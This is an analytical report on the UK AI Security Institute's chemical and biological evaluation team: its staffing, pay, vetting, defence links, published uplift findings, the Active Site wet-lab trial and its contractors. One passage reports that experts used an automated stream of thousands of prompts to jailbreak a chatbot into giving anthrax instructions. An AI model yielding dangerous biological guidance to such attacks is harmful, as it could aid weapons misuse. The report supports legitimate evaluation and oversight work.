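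Most public information about the team comes from advertisements like this one. They show which skills AISI wanted and what conditions it set, but not whom it hired. A vacancy for a virologist could mean that the team had none, or that one had just left.

### Who works on the team

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was looking for a scientist to study biological AI models. According to its job advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, the scientist would join machine-learning researchers and engineers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts, policy specialists and "talented generalists".

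The tests require staff with different kinds of expertise. A virologist can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work but may not know how to get the best answer from a model, and a machine-learning engineer usually has the opposite problem. Behavioural scientists design the studies that compare people working with and without AI. Other staff explain the results to the rest of government.

The team already included people from several backgrounds in July 2024. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Research Engineer* (2024), one of its two leaders had a doctorate in biotechnology and had worked in management consulting and venture capital, and the other was a biosecurity expert. They led scientists, engineers and "delivery leads", who managed the outside contractors writing test questions. By December 2025 Sophie Rose led the team. In 2026 AISI advertised for a co-leader to run the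 research on specialised models.

Some tests of biological misuse take place outside the team. New York Times reporters watched four AI experts get a chatbot to produce instructions for making anthrax, with an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts. AISI's Safeguards team specialises in attacks of this kind. The newspaper did not report whether a biologist had checked the instructions, which matters because a jailbroken model can produce instructions that sound confident but would not work.

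### Pay and selection

AISI offered the biological-models scientist between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on experience. The total combines an ordinary civil service salary with a technical allowance, which at some levels is nearly as large as the salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
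| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

AISI's pension contribution is 28.97 per cent of base salary, excluding the allowance. For somebody paid £145,000 in total, it is about £21,600 a year, instead of the £42,000 that the same rate would produce on the full amount.

Total pay has also not changed. The AI Security Institute's spring 2025 advertisement, *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models*, offered lower base salaries than the later one, but its allowances were higher by the same amount. At level 6, for example, the difference was £5,835. The totals for levels 4 and 6 match those AISI offered in 2024, so inflation has reduced their value.

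This probably hurts the recruitment of machine-learning engineers more than biologists. The New York Times reported that many of AISI's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, and that some called their time in government a "tour of duty". A virologist would get fewer such offers, and AISI probably pays well above what a British university would offer an early-career scientist.

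Applicants for the biological-models post go through six stages:

1. a CV and short written answers;
2. a screening interview;
3. a take-home exercise in their own subject;
4. a technical interview about that exercise;
5. a behavioural interview on communication, judgement and teamwork;
6. a 30-minute conversation with senior leaders.

AISI used a similar process in 2024, but research scientists in every subject could also expect a coding test. AISI's advertisement for *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, published alongside the biological-models one, lists the same six stages and no separate coding test. A good virologist who writes little code would therefore have a better chance than in 2024.

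### How the wanted skills changed

From an early stage, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) wanted people who understood biological AI models. In June 2024 it advertised for someone with a doctorate or equivalent experience in a field such as protein design or machine learning (*Research Scientist / Research Engineer*, 2024). The recruit would compare protein-design tools, find datasets for checking their predictions and get new models running on AISI's computers.

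The following month, AISI sought engineers, mainly to build and run automated tests. They needed strong Python skills, but experience of combining machine learning with natural science was only "nice to have". At the time, most of AISI's published evidence came from question sets, which a good software engineer could improve without knowing much biology.

By February 2025 AISI was also hiring for human uplift studies. Its advertisement for a behavioural scientist described online experiments, research inside organisations and randomised trials in a wet lab. The job included detecting participants who cheated or made little effort, a problem AISI had already had when it paid people to answer test questions.

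Later in 2025, the emphasis moved towards developers' own precautions. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* described a role reviewing companies' safety assessments, helping define which capabilities should cause alarm, and considering which chemical and biological questions a model should refuse. In December, its *Research Engineer-Scientist (Mitigations)* covered how well developers could reduce dangerous abilities by removing material from the training data, and how they might give powerful tools only to approved users.

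The two scientists AISI sought in August 2026 would spend more of their time judging evidence. The virologist needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and had to be able to tell scientifically meaningful answers from those that merely sounded plausible. AISI wanted experience of assessing dual-use risks and preferred candidates who had worked in a laboratory, but it did not require a background in machine-learning research.

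The biological-models scientist would compare a model's predictions with published experiments, expert opinion and, where appropriate, results from outside wet labs. In 2024 the equivalent recruit had mainly used computer-based tests to measure how well the tools performed. This was a change of emphasis, because the AI Safety Institute's *Technical Lead, Biological and Chemical Models*, published before the institute changed its name, already asked for knowledge of the experiments that scientists use to check protein designs. The newer job also included research on safeguards for biological models.

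### Two levels of vetting

AISI requires two kinds of government security clearance for both August 2026 posts. Security Check (SC) is the usual level for people who work with Secret material. Developed Vetting (DV) is for people who need regular access to Top Secret material. It is more intrusive and includes a long interview about the candidate's private life and finances.

Candidates for SC should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years, and DV typically requires about ten. A virologist who moved from Brazil to London in September 2021 to start a doctorate would reach the usual period for SC in September 2026 and for DV in about 2031.

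The rules were less strict in 2024, when an AI Safety Institute advertisement for research scientists, including those in chemistry and biology, required only baseline checks. AISI encouraged people of other nationalities to apply and offered to explore a secondment if they could not become civil servants. In 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* role was open only to UK nationals. The institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* role, advertised that summer, had requirements between those of the other two.

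| Date | Post | Vetting | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Research scientist, all subjects | Baseline checks | Nationality not an automatic barrier |
| Before the February 2025 renaming | Technical lead, biological and chemical models | DV | UK nationals |
| February 2025 | Behavioural scientist | Baseline checks | UK nationals |
| Spring 2025 | Scientist or engineer, biological and chemical models | DV | People who could meet the DV rules, largely UK nationals |
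| December 2025 | Safeguards researcher | SC, and DV if required | At least 2 years in the UK |
| Summer 2026 | Programme manager | SC, possibly DV | Normally 5 years in the UK, or about 10 for DV |
| August 2026 | Virologist and biological-models scientist | SC and DV | Normally 5 years in the UK, and about 10 for DV |
| September 2026 | Engineering lead | SC, possibly DV | UK nationals |

AISI did not explain why the period for SC rose from two years to five. The requirements also vary with the job, so the table does not show a steady tightening. AISI required DV for at least one senior post on specialised biological models before it had "security" in its name, but only SC for the workstream lead advertised in May 2026, who would run the same kind of research.

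These rules exclude many good candidates. Few people understand both protein-design models and biosecurity, and many of those who do have moved between countries for their training. AISI widens the field somewhat by sponsoring clearances, whereas CAISI wanted a biologist who already had one. But AISI makes continued employment conditional on obtaining the clearance, so a scientist could leave a secure job, start work with SC and then lose the post by failing DV.

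AISI also asks on the application forms for both August posts whether the candidate is a citizen of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. These countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so the question probably relates to vetting or to sharing secret material, though AISI gave no reason.

In return, AISI gets staff who can discuss Top Secret intelligence with other agencies. The vetting rules are good evidence that AISI expects its specialists to see such material, but they do not show how often anyone has used it in a test.

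### Defence science and Porton Down

Dstl has relevant expertise because its scientists at Porton Down study defences against chemical and biological agents. The UK government announced in February 2025 that AISI would work with Dstl to assess the risks of frontier AI. The announcement did not specify what they would do together or whether the work included chemistry and biology.

The programme manager's job description is much more specific. The manager would oversee the Chem-Bio team's research links with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) and others. The duties included arranging to share data, carrying out joint technical work and working out what access to classified computers the team needed. These were planned duties, so they do not prove that any joint project had finished.

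The engineering lead would "build out" the team's access to secure computers, which suggests that it had some access in 2026 but not enough. A secret test question is hard to use without such computers. Companies normally run their models on their own servers, so a tester who typed in the question would be sending it to the company. The government can run models with public weights, including many biological AI models, on its own machines. For a closed model, the developer would have to agree to install a copy on a government system.

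There is less evidence for other kinds of cooperation with Dstl:

- **Secondments:** AISI's rules for the workstream lead allowed civil servants to join on loan and staff of some other public bodies to come on secondment. A Dstl scientist could presumably use this route, but no public document names one who has.
- **Advice on threats:** AISI expected the workstream lead to use advice from experts across government. It did not name Dstl in that connection, although Dstl would be a natural choice.
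- **Laboratory access:** AISI has tested protocols in a wet lab without disclosing where. The biological-models scientist might work with "external" laboratories, which suggests that AISI has none of its own. Nothing published places its experiments at Porton Down.

The government's progress reports on its Biological Security Strategy add little. In the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2025) report, the government claimed to have set up "a standing capability" to evaluate how AI could assist chemical and biological misuse, and cited AISI's website in a footnote. It listed this under responsible innovation, which the science department oversees. A separate part of government leads on preventing biological weapons, and the Ministry of Defence leads on microbial forensics, which involves tracing where a pathogen came from.

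Dstl runs the UK Microbial Forensics Consortium, a group of laboratories developing ways to tell whether somebody has engineered a pathogen. It has paid universities and companies to build AI tools to do this. AISI's biologists would have good reason to follow this research, since a model that can design an altered virus might also help disguise the alteration. Neither progress report mentions AISI in connection with the consortium.

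The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) report mentions AISI only as the publisher of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It announces £580 million for a new laboratory at Porton Down that will research how to protect the UK and its NATO allies from biological threats. A further £115 million will go towards defending the country against threats from AI, including by using AI to improve biological security. The government did not say whether AISI would receive any of the money or use the new laboratory.

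The lack of any mention of AISI in connection with these projects is weak evidence that it has no part in them. Ministers acknowledged in both reports that they could not disclose some of the work for national security reasons, and they would likely withhold a project that combined AI tests with secret knowledge of weapons.

### Public health and the intelligence agencies

UKHSA employs specialists in infectious disease, and AISI names it as a research partner in the job description that also names Dstl. According to the 2026 progress report, UKHSA also has AI tools that help predict whether strains of bird flu could spread to people. These tools could warn doctors about a dangerous strain, but a malicious scientist might want the same predictions to choose or design one. UKHSA and AISI therefore both have an interest in knowing how accurate these models are. The public record contains no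 joint study, and no example of UKHSA giving AISI samples or laboratory time.

AISI's connections with the intelligence agencies are easier to document for the institute as a whole than for its Chem-Bio team. The New York Times reported that some AISI employees came from those agencies and that the institute worked with the agencies on emerging threats. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ. The head of GCHQ sat on the original taskforce's advisory board in 2023. But GCHQ mainly works on communications intelligence and cybersecurity, so these connections do not establish that anyone has briefed the Chem-Bio team on weapons programmes.

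In its August 2026 advertisements, AISI wrote that over the next year the Chem-Bio team would work more deeply with the "security services" than ever before. This implies that some cooperation already existed, and the DV requirement supports that reading. What the agencies provide is not public.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research is a weaker link between AISI and defence scientists. Markson (2024), in *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, listed AISI, Dstl and GCHQ among the laboratory's partners, along with universities and other public bodies. The government gave it an initial £8 million and announced it at a NATO conference on cyber defence. It was set up to study how AI affects national security, but Markson described no chemical or biological projects. It is relevant here mainly because it brought AISI and Dstl into the same partnership in November 2024, almost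 three months before AISI changed its name.

### What the security emphasis changed

The February 2025 renaming made little immediate difference to the Chem-Bio team's subject. Shortly before it, AISI told applicants that the team's mission was to help policymakers understand "safety-relevant AI capabilities" in biology and chemistry. Afterwards, the description was almost the same but said "security-relevant AI capabilities". Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security "from the start".

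For this team he was largely right. AISI's 2024 job advertisements already mentioned help for novices and the design of biological agents, and one of the senior posts required DV. AISI was therefore already working more closely with defence scientists before ministers announced it. The clearest signs of deeper cooperation, the classified computers and the shared research with Dstl, date from 2026. The new name may have made AISI a more natural partner for defence officials, but growing concern about what the models could do would probably have led them to work together anyway.

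Other parts of the institute were at greater risk of losing work. In 2024 one of its five research areas was the effect of AI on society, including unequal outcomes, psychological wellbeing and trust in information. The government said in February 2025 that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. There is a strong case that some public body should study bias in AI systems, because it is already happening and can harm people who will never encounter a biological weapon. AISI still studied some social questions, and later published research on how chatbots change people's political opinions.

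The emphasis on security could lead AISI to neglect the chemical and biological accidents that Pannu and colleagues wanted evaluators to consider. The Biological Security Strategy covers accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. Many of the same tests would apply to both accidents and deliberate misuse, since a model that can design a more transmissible virus can do so whatever the user intends. The distinction matters more for safeguards, because a filter that looks for malicious requests may let through a dangerous one from somebody with a good reason to ask.

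Closer ties with defence also make it harder for outsiders to check the results. AISI already shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, according to The New York Times, and even fewer people could see a test that drew on Top Secret material.

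## What the UK institute reported in December 2025, and how to read it

For its first two years, AISI shared its test results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. On 18 December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency as one reason for publishing the report. Its chemistry and biology chapter contains only some of AISI's findings, but it is the fullest set of chemical and biological results that either institute has released.

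### Scores on the question sets

AISI had two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Human experts averaged 38 per cent on the biology set and 48 per cent on the chemistry set. AISI reported that in biology the best models of 2025 scored 60 per cent higher than the experts.

The 60 per cent is relative to the experts' score of 38 per cent. Sixty per cent of 38 is about 23, so the best score was about 61 per cent. AISI cannot have meant percentage points, because on the same scale it put the 2022 models 40 per cent below the experts, and 40 points below 38 would be a negative score.

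| Test | Experts' score | Models compared with experts | Models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, 2022 | 38% | 40% lower | About 23% |
| Biology questions, best in 2025 | 38% | 60% higher | About 61% |
| Chemistry questions, 2025 | 48% | "Quickly catching up" | No figure in the text |
| Biology troubleshooting, best in 2025 | 44% | Almost 90% higher | About 83% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting, 2025 | 38% | Higher | No figure in the text |

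The experts held PhDs or had equivalent professional experience, for which AISI gave the example of four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know a lot about dangerous pathogens but little about why an experiment failed. A few such people could have lowered the baseline, and AISI did not publish the number of experts or their mix of backgrounds.

Models first beat the experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024. By the time of the report, every frontier model AISI tested could do so. In its summary, AISI described the best systems as up to 90 per cent better than experts "at providing troubleshooting support". This overstates the evidence, because the test consisted of written answers to prepared questions, and nobody had to act on them in a laboratory.

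Models passed the experts on image-based troubleshooting in mid-2025. Until shortly before then, the models' advice had been far worse than a PhD student's. The experts scored 42, 48 and 64 per cent on the three tasks, which AISI did not identify. AISI did not state the size of the models' lead in the text.

AISI plotted each model at its original release date, even when it had tested a later version. It acknowledged that if the later versions were better, the charts make older models look stronger than they were at launch and understate how fast models improved.

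### Protocols and plasmids

In late 2024, models began to write feasible laboratory protocols, meaning ones that scored at least 5 on AISI's 10-point scale. A year later, AISI judged that models could "consistently produce detailed and accurate protocols" for a range of complex tasks, taking only seconds.

Anthropic's results suggest that "accurate" is too generous, at least for difficult virology. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026), Anthropic found that PhD-level experts worked faster and wrote better protocols with its Mythos and Opus models than with the internet alone, but that every protocol contained critical errors that would have made a real experiment fail. The tasks probably differed from AISI's, and so did the standard, since a protocol can score 5 on AISI's scale and still contain mistakes.

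In AISI's plasmid test, models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases even when the instructions did not name them. They still struggled to design a whole plasmid because of errors such as joining the sequences in the wrong order.

AISI nevertheless wrote that AI might cut plasmid design from weeks to days. That is plausible for a trained biologist, who can let the model do the searching and then correct the order. A novice might not notice that the order was wrong. This evidence suggests that 2025 models offered more help to people who already knew how to design a plasmid.

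### What "4.7 times the odds" means

AISI also asked non-experts to write protocols for viral recovery, which means producing a virus from its genetic material. One group used frontier models and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are different from chances. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. AISI did not publish the success rate of either group, so an invented figure has to stand in for the internet group. Suppose that 20 per cent of that group wrote a feasible protocol:

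- The internet group's odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.
- The model group's odds are 0.25 × 4.7 = 1.175.
- The model group's chance is 1.175 ÷ (1 + 1.175) = 0.54, or 54 per cent.

The chance of success is therefore 2.7 times higher, not 4.7 times. With the same baseline, the two ends of AISI's interval correspond to success rates of about 41 and 66 per cent. The result also depends heavily on the baseline:

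| Internet group (invented) | Model group | Increase in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.4 times |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 times |

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates only when success is rare. AISI's figure fits both a rise from 2 to 9 per cent and a rise from 50 to 82 per cent, which would mean very different things for public safety.

AISI did not publish the number of participants either, but the study was probably quite large. If AISI made a simple comparison between two equal groups, an interval this narrow would require at least about 130 protocols in each, although some people may have written more than one.

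Some press coverage reported the result imprecisely. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* said that models made it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert could write a feasible protocol, which confuses odds with probability. It also said that AISI had tested this capability in a wet lab. AISI had tested selected protocols written by AI models in a laboratory to check its scoring, but it did not claim to have tested the protocols its participants wrote.

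Even so, the lower end of the interval is well above 1, so the models clearly helped. This is unsurprising because models could already write feasible protocols by themselves, and a participant could succeed by asking for one and submitting it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from Scale AI and SecureBio, reports similar uplift on computer-based biology tasks. Novices worked with several models on a range of problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. According to the abstract, they were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without models. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score.

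The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Hindustan Times reported that on the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28 per cent, experts scored 22 per cent, and the latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The novices' answers left out much of the information the models could provide.

### AISI's claim about novices in the laboratory

AISI reported, based on internal studies, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM." It added that participants who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed.

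AISI did not disclose the tasks, the number of people or their success rate. Most importantly, it gave no result for people without a model, a comparison that AISI's glossary requires of a human uplift study. Some of the novices might have succeeded without a model, so the statement is not a finding about uplift.

The link between heavier use and success is also weaker evidence that the model helped than it sounds. A determined participant will probably ask the model more questions and repeat failed steps more often, and someone who gets further into an experiment has more to ask about. In both cases, use and success would rise together even if the model's answers were useless.

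### The Active Site trial

Two months later, the non-profit research group Active Site published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial that did have a control group. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

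The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They were given a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA into plasmids, and produce a virus. The researchers chose adeno-associated virus, which cannot replicate on its own and is generally easier to make than influenza.

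Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
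| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling plasmids (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues broke the later tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21. People with models also grew their cells successfully about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was statistically significant, at 80 per cent against 63 per cent.

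So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Suppose a model raised the chance of success on each of three independent tasks from 40 to 50 per cent. The chance of completing all three would nearly double, from 6.4 to 12.5 per cent, but in groups of 76 that would mean nine or ten people finishing instead of about five. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish. At the rate they observed, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

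The researchers therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but it may have given none. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

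The trial may also overstate or understate how much AI would help a real attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. But participants could not study at home, and 40 per cent of those with AI models never uploaded a picture for advice. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published reflections by one of the trial's authors, who thought it was not yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

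### What went wrong with the plasmids

Many people took the result as evidence that tacit knowledge was still protecting the public. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later SecureBio and RAND study of the participants' conversations and notebooks, complicates that view. It looked at plasmid assembly, which begins with a problem that people can solve entirely on a computer. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and a method of joining them.

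In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models had requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them made both plasmids. This looked like a failure of practical skill, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 started the lab work with a plan that could have worked.

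The success rate at the bench was therefore at most 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56), so most of the novices who chose correctly still failed. The 41 per cent may overstate the novices' skill, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful.

Rodriguez and colleagues attributed part of the low uplift to bad advice from the models. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice would struggle to spot such an answer. But bad advice cannot fully explain the low success rate, since only 18 per cent of the internet group, which had no model, made the plasmids.

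### How the two sets of findings fit together

AISI's sentence about novices would be just as true of the Active Site trial, in which novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. More than two-thirds of them grew the cells, and four completed the whole core sequence. Five novices without a model also completed the sequence. AISI reported only whether novices could succeed with a model, not how much difference the model made, which the trial measured.

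The protocol-writing study did measure a difference, but on a written task. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7 in the Active Site trial, about 25 per cent of the people with models would have succeeded, 3.8 times the internet group's rate of 6.6 per cent. Around 19 people with models would have finished instead of four. The trial's interval for this ratio has an upper limit of 2.6, so an effect that large is unlikely, and the large benefit AISI found in protocol writing did not fully carry over to laboratory work.

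Some of the failures came from the models' advice rather than from participants' laboratory work. In the plasmid task, many participants had flawed plans because the models suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. AISI had found a similar weakness when models tried to design plasmids on their own. Both results suggest that the models of 2025 were much better at explaining a procedure than at working out exactly which sequences to join.

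The findings on heavier use seem to conflict. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells. But their estimate was imprecise, compatible with anything from somewhat lower odds of success for heavier users to odds more than twice as high. AISI could therefore have seen a real association in its own studies, but that would not prove that the model caused the success.

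Newer models probably don't explain the more positive tone of AISI's report. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and AISI's report covered models released up to that October, so its models were probably not much newer. AISI may have set easier tasks, given more instruction or recruited people with more experience. Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered without a description of its studies.

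AISI probably knew about the trial's design, because Alex Anwyl-Irvine is listed as a contributor to AISI's report and, according to Active Site, was also on the trial's advisory board. AISI's report did not discuss the trial, whose results were still unpublished.

The age of the models matters more for predicting the results of future trials. Rodriguez and colleagues reported that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes found in the trial, and handled badly written questions much better. They expected that future trials could find greater uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but better advice about plasmids would remove only one of the obstacles, and testing the prediction requires another trial. Active Site planned a follow-up for later in 2026.

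Such trials are affordable for a government. METR put the cost of the first at $1.9 million and suggested running one about every six months, perhaps through government institutes. One trial would use almost a fifth of CAISI's annual budget but only about 2 per cent of AISI's. METR saw the shortage of people who can organise a trial as a bigger obstacle than money.

### Should AISI publish more than aggregates?

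AISI published combined results without naming any model or company. It said it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. The UK government was less modest in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, promising "hard numbers" on a subject that had suffered from speculation.

The report contains some hard numbers, and its expert baselines are especially useful because they let readers convert relative scores into absolute ones. But outsiders cannot repeat the tests or learn which results AISI left out. The charts also show only the best score so far. If five successive models scored 50, 45, 61, 40 and 55 per cent, the chart would show 50, 50, 61, 61 and 61, so readers could not see that the two latest models scored lower than the third or that scores varied widely between developers.

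The risk of misuse justifies keeping dangerous questions and high-risk procedures secret. AISI also has to respect companies' confidentiality, because it relies on them to grant access voluntarily.

Neither reason fully explains why AISI leaves out the names of models that are already public. It has named models in its cyber work, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in an evaluation listed on its website in May 2026. By October 2026, it had also published cyber results for the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it can test without privileged access. AISI might answer that a biology ranking would tell an attacker which model to choose. This is a fair concern, but developers often publish biology scores for their own models.

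The case for withholding basic statistics is much weaker. Publishing the number of people in the protocol-writing study and each group's success rate would not help anyone make a weapon or reveal anything about a company's plans. The same is true of a control-group result for the wet-lab studies, if AISI has one. Readers need these figures to tell a large effect from a small one.

Active Site showed that fuller publication is possible. It named the models, reported every success rate and described its methods, after an advisory board considered the ethical risks of publishing. Its choice of a harmless virus made this easier, and AISI may have used tasks that are harder to describe safely. But AISI could still publish the percentages without describing the tasks in detail.

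Publishing them would also help people judge the danger, because an odds ratio without a baseline is a poor basis for estimating risk. In the excerpted findings of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, specialists' and experienced forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved notably closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. They also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

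### Newer figures

AISI planned to publish regular editions of the trends report, but no second edition or newer chemical and biological scores appear to be public. The report's scores describe models that were at least a year old by November 2026. AISI also said in December 2025 that it aimed to release more of its research on how people use models in wet labs, but those results do not appear to be public either.

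The team has continued to publish on other questions. In October 2026 it released a full paper with a new test of whether AI agents can rebuild specialised biological tools, and introduced the test in AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). AISI wrote there that its Chem-Bio team shares findings directly with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments, so those groups may have seen more recent scores than the public has.

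## How work is divided with outside contractors

AISI's Chem-Bio team has about 20 people, too few to write hundreds of expert questions, find specialists to answer them and run laboratory trials alone. It pays outside contractors to do much of this work, while its own staff decide what to test, run the models and brief officials. CAISI, which has far less money, also pays contractors to develop chemical and biological tests.

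Most of the evidence comes from contract notices, which give prices and dates but describe the work in only a sentence or two. As a result, they often don't show what a government received from the contractor it paid.

### The UK's suppliers

The Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI, relied on partners from the start. In September 2023 it named a team at RAND as one of them, and the next month it announced contracts with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and two British AI companies, Faculty and Advai. According to IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023), these contracts would address how AI can improve human capabilities in specialised fields, which is roughly what "uplift" means.

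Of the three, Gryphon has the obvious connection to biology. Faculty's role in this subject is unclear. It won a later contract worth £298,630, but the work was for AISI's Safeguards team, which wanted better models of how people attack AI systems, according to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department, which signs its contracts.)

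Gryphon began another contract in January 2024, which DSIT awarded without competition. DSIT justified this in *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024) by saying that only Gryphon could supply the service. The eight-week contract was worth $334,523. In March, DSIT added four weeks at the same weekly rate of about $42,000 (DSIT, 2024), which suggests that Gryphon charged for its staff's time rather than for each question it wrote.

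DSIT (2024) gave the same reason for hiring FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation, to supply "tool-enabled bio evals". These were presumably biology tests in which a model can use software. Both contracts ended in April 2024, the month AISI ran the tests it published in May. Gryphon may therefore have helped write the 600 private questions, but DSIT described its work only as "analysis and research".

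By July 2024 DSIT had begun to invite competing bids. Deloitte, a professional services firm, beat three other bidders to build a set of automated benchmarks that DSIT wanted to cover the full range of relevant chemical and biological capabilities. In August DSIT sought a supplier for a larger job (*AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, 2024) that included calibrating autograders, supporting human uplift studies and testing whether models comply with harmful requests. Deloitte also won that contract.

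| Supplier | Date | Value | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Scientific | January to April 2024 | £392,487 | "Analysis and research" |
| FutureHouse | February to April 2024 | £235,084 | Biology tests with tools |
| Deloitte | Signed July 2024 | £400,000 | Automated chemistry and biology benchmarks |
| Imperial College Projects | Signed August 2024 | £210,281 | Laboratory uplift trial |
| Deloitte | Signed February 2025 | £950,000 | Questions, rubrics, expert baselines, expert grading and support for uplift studies |

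The five contracts total about £2.2 million. AISI has probably spent more than this on chemistry and biology, because it also has large contracts that serve several teams. For example, it paid a company called Smarter Society £2.3 million to run a fund for outside evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025. DSIT (2025) said that AISI wanted to "massively increase" its number of tests, but did not list the subjects.

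### Trials with human participants

Imperial College Projects, a company linked to Imperial College London, agreed to run a randomised laboratory trial. According to DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024), groups of people with different levels of biology expertise would carry out a task with help from internet search, a language model or a human expert.

Comparing the model with a human expert makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose 20 per cent of people succeed with search, 35 per cent with a model and 60 per cent with an expert beside them. The model raises the success rate over search by 15 percentage points and the expert raises it by 40, so the model provides a little over a third of the expert's benefit.

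AISI's December 2025 statement about novices in the laboratory gave no result for people without a model. The Imperial trial under this contract was supposed to include such a group. If the trial went ahead as planned and contributed to the statement, AISI may have a comparison that it has not released. The trial was probably small, since its budget was about a seventh of the Active Site trial's cost.

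AISI has since paid for participant recruitment on a much larger scale. In August 2025 it signed a £5 million contract with Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. DSIT (2025) expected about 20 human uplift studies, averaging 200 people (about 4,000 in total) and four hours each, as well as 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people. The contract does not mention chemistry or biology. Four hours is enough to write a laboratory protocol but not to carry out most of the tasks in the Active Site trial.

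AISI still seems to depend on others for laboratory work. Deloitte expected to subcontract 9 per cent of its second contract, or about £85,500, for wet-lab studies, according to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025). In August 2026 AISI told applicants for its biological-models post that they would use "external wet-lab collaborations" where appropriate. Neither source names the subcontractor or partners.

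### What the US institute buys

In April 2025 the US AI Safety Institute began looking for organisations to develop chemical and biological tests. According to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, they would provide evaluations and benchmarks "on an as-needed basis" to support testing before a model's release. The plan continued after the institute was renamed CAISI in June, and NIST awarded several agreements on 14 August.

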